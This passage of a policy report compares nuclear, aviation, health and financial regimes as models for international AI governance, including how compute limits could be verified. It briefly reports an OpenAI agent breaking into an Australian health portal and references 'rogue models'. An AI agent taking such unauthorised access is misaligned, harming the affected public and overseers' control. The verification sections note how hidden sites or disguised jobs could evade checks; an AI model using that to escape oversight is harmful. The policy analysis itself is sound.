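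For most countries, the duty to accept inspection comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it. They were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. In their first drafts, in 1965, they disagreed over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies. The United States dropped the plans, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts in Geneva. They left the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it, and filled it in the following January. Other governments obtained promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of disarmament talks in good faith. The treaty entered into force in March 1970.

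Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons and need not accept inspection. All other parties must forgo nuclear weapons and, under Article III, conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this "structural domination", because the inspected countries have little control over how the system is enforced. An AI treaty that let the leading developers' governments inspect everyone else would attract the same complaint.

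Under a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect in time any diversion of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. More than 140 states have accepted it, but it is optional.

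*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for a special inspection if its information is insufficient. It asked North Korea for one in 1993, but North Korea refused, and the IAEA cannot force a country to admit its inspectors. If the agency's 35-country Board of Governors finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The board reported Syria in 2011 over a secret reactor, but the Council took no action.

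### Aviation standards and market access

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its council of 36 states adopts technical standards as annexes to the convention by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 90, an annex takes effect after three months, or a longer period if the council sets one, unless a majority of member states register disapproval.

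A state that finds a standard impracticable can keep its own rule, but Article 38 requires it to tell ICAO immediately how its rule differs. ICAO then informs the other members. States cannot keep their own rules for flights over the high seas, where Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot fine a government or ground a plane, but other countries may refuse to recognise certificates issued below the minimum standards. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the US regulator lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did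 not restore the rating until 2025.

ICAO's Annex 13 is already close to the incident-reporting rule. When a civil aircraft has an accident or serious incident abroad, the annex requires the country where it happened to notify, with a minimum of delay, the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Those countries can take part in the investigation. Its aim is to prevent another accident and not to assign blame, which makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to be candid. The Chicago Convention, to which the annex belongs, does not cover military aircraft.

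### Health rules that bind unless a state objects

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses opt-out rule-making, in which a technical rule binds every member that does not object by a deadline. Under Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt regulations by simple majority on a few subjects, including how to stop disease spreading between countries. A member can object by rejecting the regulations or entering a reservation.

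The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, set a timetable much like the one in the incident-reporting rule. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event and, if the event might be an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify the WHO, for a total of 72 hours. The WHO can also ask a government about reports from other sources, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

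The Assembly amended the regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. Among other changes, the amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and provided for each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations. Most governments had until 19 July 2025 to object. A few had until March 2026, because they had earlier refused an amendment that shortened the deadline.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the WHO's International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, saying that they threatened American sovereignty. It was already leaving the WHO, but its officials said the amendments would have bound it anyway if it had not rejected them. Israel and Italy also rejected them, and Austria objected so that its parliament would have time to approve them. The amendments took effect for the large majority of the 196 parties on 19 September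 2025, less than 16 months after the vote. The UN cybercrime convention, by contrast, had three ratifications almost two years after the General Assembly adopted it. A government that takes no action is bound under an opt-out procedure but not under a treaty that requires ratification.

A lack of reports does not prove that governments are complying, however. The WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received a reply on 3 January, past the 24-hour limit. Governments also have reasons not to report. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron Covid variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. A government that reports an AI incident might similarly find its companies' products banned.

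### Proposals for an AI agency

UN Secretary-General Guterres backed a new AI agency at the Security Council in July 2023 and compared it to the bodies the UN had set up for nuclear energy, aviation safety and climate change, CNN reported. He then appointed an advisory group of 39 experts. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend an agency.

The advisers thought the nuclear comparison was imperfect because nuclear work depends on particular materials, many of them in government hands, whereas AI is spread across companies, countries and uses. People also disagreed about how serious the risks of AI were, and the advisers preferred to begin with lighter bodies that could build a common understanding. The General Assembly created two of these, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The advisers also wrote that states might need an institution that could monitor,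 verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked states to establish a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He has no power to create the framework himself, and a body with the right to inspect developers would need a treaty.

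In the most recent proposal from governments, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, ask UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the proposal also calls for joint reporting of serious security incidents.

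Twenty-two states signed the declaration in New York in September 2026, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico report. The declaration is a political commitment and does not include a draft treaty. Germany's chancellor supported it, but Britain, China, France, Italy and the United States had not signed. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people would not reject the body just because of its UN connection.

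*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 academic paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its members would set minimum standards for national regulation, and the organisation would check whether each country applied them, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The proposal excludes military AI. It would need a founding treaty and matching trade laws, and no government has adopted it.

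This design depends on market access, which works in aviation partly because the United States, one of the largest markets, enforces the standards. But the United States is also home to most frontier AI developers and has told the Security Council that it rejects a global AI regulator. If it declined certification, Australia would have to stop buying American AI, which is hard to imagine. The threat of losing market access would work better against a smaller country that wanted to host an unregulated developer.

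Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went furthest by writing a full draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. The treaty would prohibit developing superintelligence. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetical operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that would make AI more capable.

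The draft treaty gives control to an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips and inspect data centres, and its director could tighten the limits at once if delay posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members accepted it. Two governments could therefore rewrite the rules for all other parties, a greater inequality than in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the draft would also restrict the two leading powers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the states that led its drafting keep their nuclear weapons.

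Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and no government has proposed their text. Some legislators are pursuing the same aim. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a British bill to ban superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, and a similar one in the US Congress. Both also seek international agreement. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British parliament backed the British bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. If passed, either bill would bind only people and companies under national law.

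China has gone further than any other government in creating an international AI organisation. Its premier proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and that the organisation is outside the UN system. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

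The Shanghai agreement appears to be a treaty, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* describes it as one. But a treaty can create an organisation without giving it power over its members. The organisation's aims, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), include wider cooperation, more access to AI, and safe and ethical use. Published accounts mention no right to inspect developers and no procedure for making binding rules. The United States and its main allies are not among the reported signatories, so even a strict rule from the organisation would not cover most frontier developers.

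### What AI inspectors could count

Campaigners for an "IAEA for AI" assume that inspectors would have something to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the nuclear analogy argue that software spreads and changes in ways that uranium does not, and that governments have had no shock like the bombing of Hiroshima to unite them. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's diplomatic academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI agency like the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

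AI chips are the best thing for inspectors to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight sets of proposals, points out that one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new AI chip and track it to a data centre.

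Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has confirmed which buildings house only 15 per cent of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

Large data centres can be counted. A satellite can usually recognise one with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, because it uses about 10 megawatts and has big cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The table uses these findings to test the training ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The times in the table assume each chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

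| Size of site, in H100 equivalents | Power | Time to perform 10^24 operations | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | About 3 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | About 29 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nearly 10 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16, the draft's limit for an unmonitored site | Under 0.02 MW | About 5 years | Two servers in a room |

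A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the draft's ban in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. A ban with a much higher threshold would be easier to enforce. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest known models of 2025, would take 10,000 of these chips about four years, so anyone trying to finish sooner in secret would need a site too big to hide easily. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from one study, that a government trying to conceal a site might hide a larger one, and that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers do.

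Any fixed limit on computing becomes weaker as AI research progresses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at their limit would, after two years, produce a model as capable as one that takes nine times as much computing today. They therefore also want to restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than hardware because it needs no dedicated building and researchers can work anywhere.

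Periodic or surprise inspections of known data centres need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a site could be ready within two years. These checks would show whether anyone had added or removed chips, but not what the chips were doing.

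To enforce rules on training, inspectors would have to tell a training run from the ordinary use of a finished model, without seeing the company's secrets or its customers' data. Researchers are working on several methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could later check it against what the operator declared. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a cheat might disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. Inspectors also could not detect a stolen model by taking inventory, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

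Governments could try some of these checks before agreeing on any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial. Officials could inspect foreign data centres by video, or ask a buyer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips to prove that it still has them. The history of arms control also suggests starting small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements for years, and that the first treaties of the 1970s relied on satellites and other national intelligence. The paper proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters of chips.

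Research from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the nuclear comparison only in part. An agency could probably verify a cap on very large training runs if the main chip-making and AI-developing states gave it access. But it could not confidently verify a low cap, a ban on research, or where every copy of a model is.

Counting chips would not have exposed the Medicare breach either, because OpenAI's agent did not need a secret data centre or a forbidden training run. Only a record of the agent's actions, which OpenAI had, would have revealed the break-in.

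### The incident-reporting rule as an opt-out regulation

Agencies already require some of the warnings that the incident-reporting rule would demand. If a pathogen made with a frontier model caused an outbreak, the health regulations would apply, because they cover disease from any source. If AI software caused an airliner to crash, Annex 13 would apply. But the WHO can make regulations only on health, and ICAO only on civil aviation. Neither body could extend its mandate to cover an agent that broke into a statistics portal.

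States would therefore first need a founding treaty for a new agency, and they would have to ratify it in the ordinary way. The treaty would have to

- create an assembly of member states and an office to receive warnings
- define AI incidents as a subject on which the assembly may adopt regulations
- fix the majority needed for a regulation and the period for objections
- require members to pass laws that bind developers on their territory
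- say whether members may enter reservations, for example for military laboratories.

The assembly could then adopt the incident-reporting rule by vote. If the treaty copied the WHO's present timetable, members would have ten months to object after the agency notified them, and two months later the rule would bind those that had not objected. The assembly could amend the rule the same way. If a 72-hour reporting deadline proved too slow, it could vote for 24 hours without asking 100 parliaments to ratify a new text. Being able to change rules without new ratification is the main attraction of opt-out rule-making for a technology that changes so quickly.

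An AI body would not bind a state determined to oppose its rules. The United States could stay out of the founding treaty, or join and then reject the rule, as it rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations. Members could respond with trade restrictions, as Trager and colleagues propose, but their dependence on American models makes that just as unlikely here.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a simpler precedent that does not rely on an opt-out procedure. Governments negotiated it at the IAEA after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, about which the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. They adopted the convention on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later because it needed only three states to consent. If an accident could send significant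 radiation across a border, a party must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, even if the accident is at a private company's plant. China, the Soviet Union and the United States had all joined by the end of 1988.

The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents requires much less of governments than inspection does. It makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, which helped the military powers accept it. The IAEA was also ready to host the talks and pass on warnings. A treaty limited to AI incidents could follow the same model, with a small office relaying messages instead of a full agency. The 1986 negotiators also had the advantage that any government with a detector could measure the radiation, which had already drifted over much of Europe. By contrast, the victim of an intrusion by an AI agent may not notice it, so states could more easily believe that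 a failure to report would go undiscovered.

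## The G20 and G7: agreement among leaders and how it can become law

The G7 and the G20 bring together the leaders of the countries where most frontier AI developers work. Neither group can make law or run an inspectorate. But G20 leaders once asked for stricter rules on bank capital, and G7 leaders asked for rules against money laundering. Both sets of rules now bind banks across most of the world because countries adopted them in national law, without a treaty.

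### Two clubs without a charter

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G20 has 19 countries, including China, India and Russia, plus the EU and the African Union. G20 members produce about 85 per cent of the world's output, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul. The G7 summits began in 1975 after an oil crisis, and G20 leaders first met in 2008 during a banking crisis.

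Neither the G20 nor the G7 has a founding treaty, a permanent secretariat or a voting rule. One member holds the presidency for a year, sets the agenda and hosts the summit. Officials known as sherpas negotiate a declaration beforehand, normally by consensus. These declarations are political commitments and use phrases such as "we aim to".

Without a charter, a member also has little protection against exclusion. The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025, and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that he would not invite South Africa's government to any meeting. He accused it of obstructing negotiations, leaking confidential information and pushing a divisive agenda, according to Martí Noticias, a US-funded news service. South Africa has belonged to the G20 since its creation in 1999, but it had no treaty to invoke. In the Geneva weapons talks, by contrast,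 Russia could keep observers out, but no one could exclude a party to the convention.

### What the leaders have agreed on AI

The G20 took its first text on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019. A month later, G20 ministers meeting in Japan adopted the five main ones as the G20 AI Principles, and the leaders welcomed them at Osaka, calling them non-binding. China and Russia, which are not OECD members, thus accepted its wording. One principle is that AI systems should be secure and safe throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse, but nobody is responsible for checking whether they are.

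The G7 dealt with security in much more detail. Its leaders started a process at Hiroshima in May 2023, and that October they published a code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced systems. Under the code's eleven actions, developers should test models for dangerous abilities (including help with weapons and cyberattacks), protect model files from theft, and "work towards" sharing information about incidents.

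In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire about how a company manages risk. About 20 organisations responded in the first round, and the OECD published their answers. It does not verify them, and a company that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty. OpenAI had pledged to take part, but it waited 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell Australia.

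| Text | Main subject | Does it ask for incident reports? |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Growth and trust, with one principle on security and safety | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Security risks from advanced models | Yes, as a voluntary aim for companies |
| G20 declarations of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Growth, jobs and development | No |
| G7 statement at Kananaskis, 2025 | Adoption by businesses and public services | No |
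| G20 ministers at Chapel Hill, 2026 | Growth and lighter regulation | No |

The Hiroshima code is the only one of these texts mainly about security, and China had no part in it. The G20 includes China but has mostly discussed AI as a source of growth. France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Australia is not a G7 member, and a G7 declaration would not have given it a legal right to a warning.

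### The American presidency and the Miami summit

President Trump said the 2026 G20 agenda would be about "eliminating burdensome regulations", affordable energy and new technologies, TRT World reported. Brazil ran 22 working groups during its 2024 presidency. The United States kept four, on growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who thought the United States had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

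The G20 addressed AI under the theme of innovation. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, and a White House official said beforehand that Washington would press them not to set up new institutions to govern AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the United States opposed any body that could write rules and offered none of its own. Canada signalled that it wanted more weight on public trust and safety.

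The ministers adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, said every G20 nation endorsed them, including China and Russia. He can only have meant every nation that the United States had invited. The text itself is worded more narrowly, on behalf of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill".

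Business Standard also reports that the principles urge countries to avoid creating new regulators for AI. The published text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), contains no such sentence. It asks governments to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and to limit new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. It also asks them to weigh the cost of delaying a technology and to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing it. International cooperation is to be voluntary.

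The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects on which ministers agreed: innovation policy, opportunity, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. In its longer ministerial statement, the G20 (2026) repeatedly calls for "secure and trustworthy" AI but does not ask anyone to test a frontier model or report an incident. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, who attended, told reporters afterwards that recent attacks by rogue models would require governments to coordinate closely.

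The wording of the principles does not rule out the incident-reporting rule. The text would support a government that argued that an AI agent's break-in abroad is the kind of novel problem existing law fails to cover. Setting up an office to pass warnings between countries would be harder, given what the United States said before the meeting.

The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort in Miami, where they are expected to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. Rubio expects delegations from 34 countries, but the United States has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul. Both institutions have helped check how countries apply financial standards, so the summit will lack their experience in turning leaders' promises into commitments that outsiders can assess. NDTV Profit expects the exclusion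 of South Africa, the war in Ukraine and trade disputes to complicate any joint declaration.

### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to put AI security at the top of the agenda. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. He pointed to the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, which agreed on principles for each country to put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

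On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

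The guardrail on openness resembles the half of the incident-reporting rule that concerns developers, but it does not mention governments warning each other. Downing Street has not said that the compact would be a treaty, and the G20's record suggests it would be a political commitment instead. President Macron's Paris Call of November 2026 also asked for better incident reporting but specified no sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026).

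The timetable is slow for what Burnham called a dangerous tipping point. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he acknowledged the world could not wait until then. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is supposed to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit so that officials can start on the details.

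Who would join is less clear. The British government has spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to the Emirati newspaper The National in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. A coalition of the willing would be quicker to form, but it might include neither country.

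Britain has also put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That may spare British developers rules that others don't face, but it means Burnham is asking other governments to adopt a duty that Britain has not yet placed on its own companies. The history of banking rules suggests that a country has more success in negotiations when it can offer a working rule and threaten to apply it to foreign firms.

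### How Basel III became national law

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors do. In 2008 many banks had too little of it, and governments had to rescue them. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders called for stricter capital rules by the end of 2010.

The leaders left the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision to write the rules. The committee is a group of central banks and regulators that dates from 1974 and meets in Switzerland. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. Its Basel III standard requires a bank to hold common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, worth at least 4.5 per cent of its assets after weighting them for risk. The previous minimum was 2 per cent. A further buffer of 2.5 per cent brings the total to 7 per cent, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €7 billion.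 If the bank dips into the buffer, it has to restrict dividends and bonuses.

G20 leaders endorsed the Basel III banking standards in Seoul in November 2010, but banks had no new duty until 2013, when the EU passed a regulation and a directive and American regulators issued their own rules. From then on, a bank that fell short was breaking domestic law, and its supervisor could act against it.

Since 2012 the committee has sent teams of experts to compare each member's rules with the common standard and has published a grade for each. In December 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because European law required less capital for loans to small businesses. The EU kept most of the exceptions. Investors were stricter in some ways, comparing banks' capital ratios and charging weaker banks more to borrow. Most large banks met the full 7 per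 cent years before the 2019 deadline.

Countries have followed the rules less closely where the United States hesitated. The Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017. American regulators proposed it in 2023 but had to start again after a fierce campaign by banks. Britain and the EU then postponed parts of their own versions to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage.

Burnham's working groups had an older and blunter precedent. In January 1987, with the committee making slow progress, American and British regulators announced a joint capital standard. Foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London saw they might have to meet it. Japan accepted similar terms within months, and the committee adopted its first accord in July 1988. Two governments were enough because they controlled the two markets that every large bank needed. Britain has no comparable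 position in AI, and the United States, which does, opposes the project.

### How the Financial Action Task Force makes a recommendation hurt

G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. It began with 16 members and now has about 40. Regional partner bodies bring the number of countries and territories committed to its standards to more than 200. The FATF is not based on a treaty. It issued forty recommendations in 1990 and added rules on terrorist financing in October 2001.

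One part of the system works almost exactly like the incident-reporting rule. Each country should require banks by law to promptly report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit, which should be able to share what it learns with its counterparts abroad.

The FATF checks this by sending assessors from other countries. They read the laws, spend about two weeks interviewing officials and bankers, and write a report that the full membership debates before publication. They grade the laws separately from how well the system works in practice, so a government cannot pass just by enacting a law it does not enforce.

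A country with poor results gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea are on a separate black list, and the FATF asks its members to take stronger precautions with them.

Grey-listing does not require sanctions, but banks in other countries fear fines for handling dirty money. HSBC, for instance, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over its failures to prevent money laundering. Banks therefore ask customers in a listed country more questions, process their payments more slowly and sometimes drop them. EU law also requires extra checks on dealings with countries on the EU's own list, which mostly follows the FATF's. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the IMF in 2021 that grey-listing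 reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

South Africa's experience shows that this pressure can change both a country's laws and how it enforces them. A FATF report in October 2021 found serious weaknesses in how South Africa fought financial crime. Parliament amended five laws in December 2022, but the FATF grey-listed the country two months later because enforcement was still poor. South Africa then completed 22 required actions, which included more investigations and prosecutions, and came off the list in October 2025.

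Powerful countries face less pressure to comply. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for identifying companies' real owners, because criminals could hide behind anonymous American firms, but the FATF never grey-listed the country. Congress passed an ownership-reporting law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. The FATF decides by consensus, and banks are very unlikely to cut off the country that issues the dollar.

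### The same steps for AI incidents

The incident-reporting rule could follow this path without a treaty or a Security Council vote, but as of early December 2026, very little of the path is in place.

| Step | Bank capital | Money laundering | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders ask for a rule | G20, 2009 | G7, 1989 | Britain hopes for this in 2027 |
| A technical body writes it | Basel Committee | FATF | None has the task |
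| Countries put it in national law | In all the main financial centres | In most countries | Some reporting duties in the EU and California |
| Outsiders assess each country | Teams of foreign regulators | Teams of foreign officials | None |
| Markets punish poor results | Dearer borrowing | Slower payments, less investment | None |

The OECD is one candidate to write the standard. It already runs the Hiroshima questionnaire, and in 2025 it published a common format for describing AI incidents. But China and India are not members and might not trust it to write more than principles. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators, has a format that banks can use to report cyber and other incidents. Its chair told G20 finance ministers in 2026 that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan. The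 board could start with AI incidents at banks, but that would leave out an incident at a health portal, and the reports would come from victims instead of AI developers.

A committee of existing national officials, with no legal powers, would probably be the easiest design to reconcile with American views. The Basel Committee has worked that way for half a century. The US government might still see such a committee as one of the new institutions it asked the G20 not to create.

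AI security assessors could not count incidents that stay secret. People who assess money-laundering controls have the same difficulty and deal with it by grading the system instead. AI security assessors could send a country's contact point a practice alert on a Sunday night and time the reply. They could also compare developers' internal security records with the notices their government received. Such a check on OpenAI in late August 2026 would have found an entry about an Australian health portal but no matching notice. Developers would resist opening those records to foreign officials, so the assessors might have to rely on the host country's regulator to do the comparison.

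The penalty is the hardest part to create. Banks avoid a grey-listed country because they could be fined for dealing with it. A hospital faces no comparable risk when it buys a model from a country with no reporting law. Governments could create such a risk, for example by refusing to buy AI systems from listed countries, or insurers could charge more to cover customers who use those systems. Like the import bans that Trager and colleagues propose, these measures would work much better against a small country than against the United States.

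The United States could impose a strong penalty itself. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which affected even close allies in Europe, according to Business Standard. If it made access to its best models depend on a country's reporting record, many governments would pass the law quickly. American control of the dollar similarly gave the FATF's lists much of their force. But such a penalty would work only for a standard that Washington wanted, and only Washington would police American developers.

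Even with every piece in place, these measures would not create a binding rule between states. National law would require developers to report incidents to their own government, but that government's promise to warn others within 72 hours would not be legally binding unless two countries wrote it into a treaty. Such a promise could still work well between governments that trust each other, since financial intelligence units exchange information every day, often under memoranda that create no legal duty. But if the United States waited a month to tell Australia about the next Medicare breach, assessors could mark the United States down, while Australia would have no legal claim.

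## AI summits and open calls: promises by states and companies

Governments have also made promises about AI at summits that no international organisation runs. The host drafts a text, often after consulting companies, and each participant decides whether to sign. One refusal cannot stop the others from signing, whereas in the Geneva weapons talks it can block agreement. But a government that signs takes on no legal duty.

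### The summits from 2023 to 2026

| Meeting | Text | Signatories | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | None among those attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement, with separate company commitments | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61, including China | Britain, United States |
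| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including China and the United States | None among the leading AI powers |
| The Hague, February 2023 (military AI) | Call to action | About 60 countries, including China and the United States | Israel |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military AI) | Blueprint for action | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |
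| A Coruña, February 2026 (military AI) | Pathways to action | 35 of the 85 countries attending | China, United States |

At Bletchley, governments agreed to study frontier risks together and stressed the need to test models for dangers to national security, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023). In Seoul, they promised to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to aim to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

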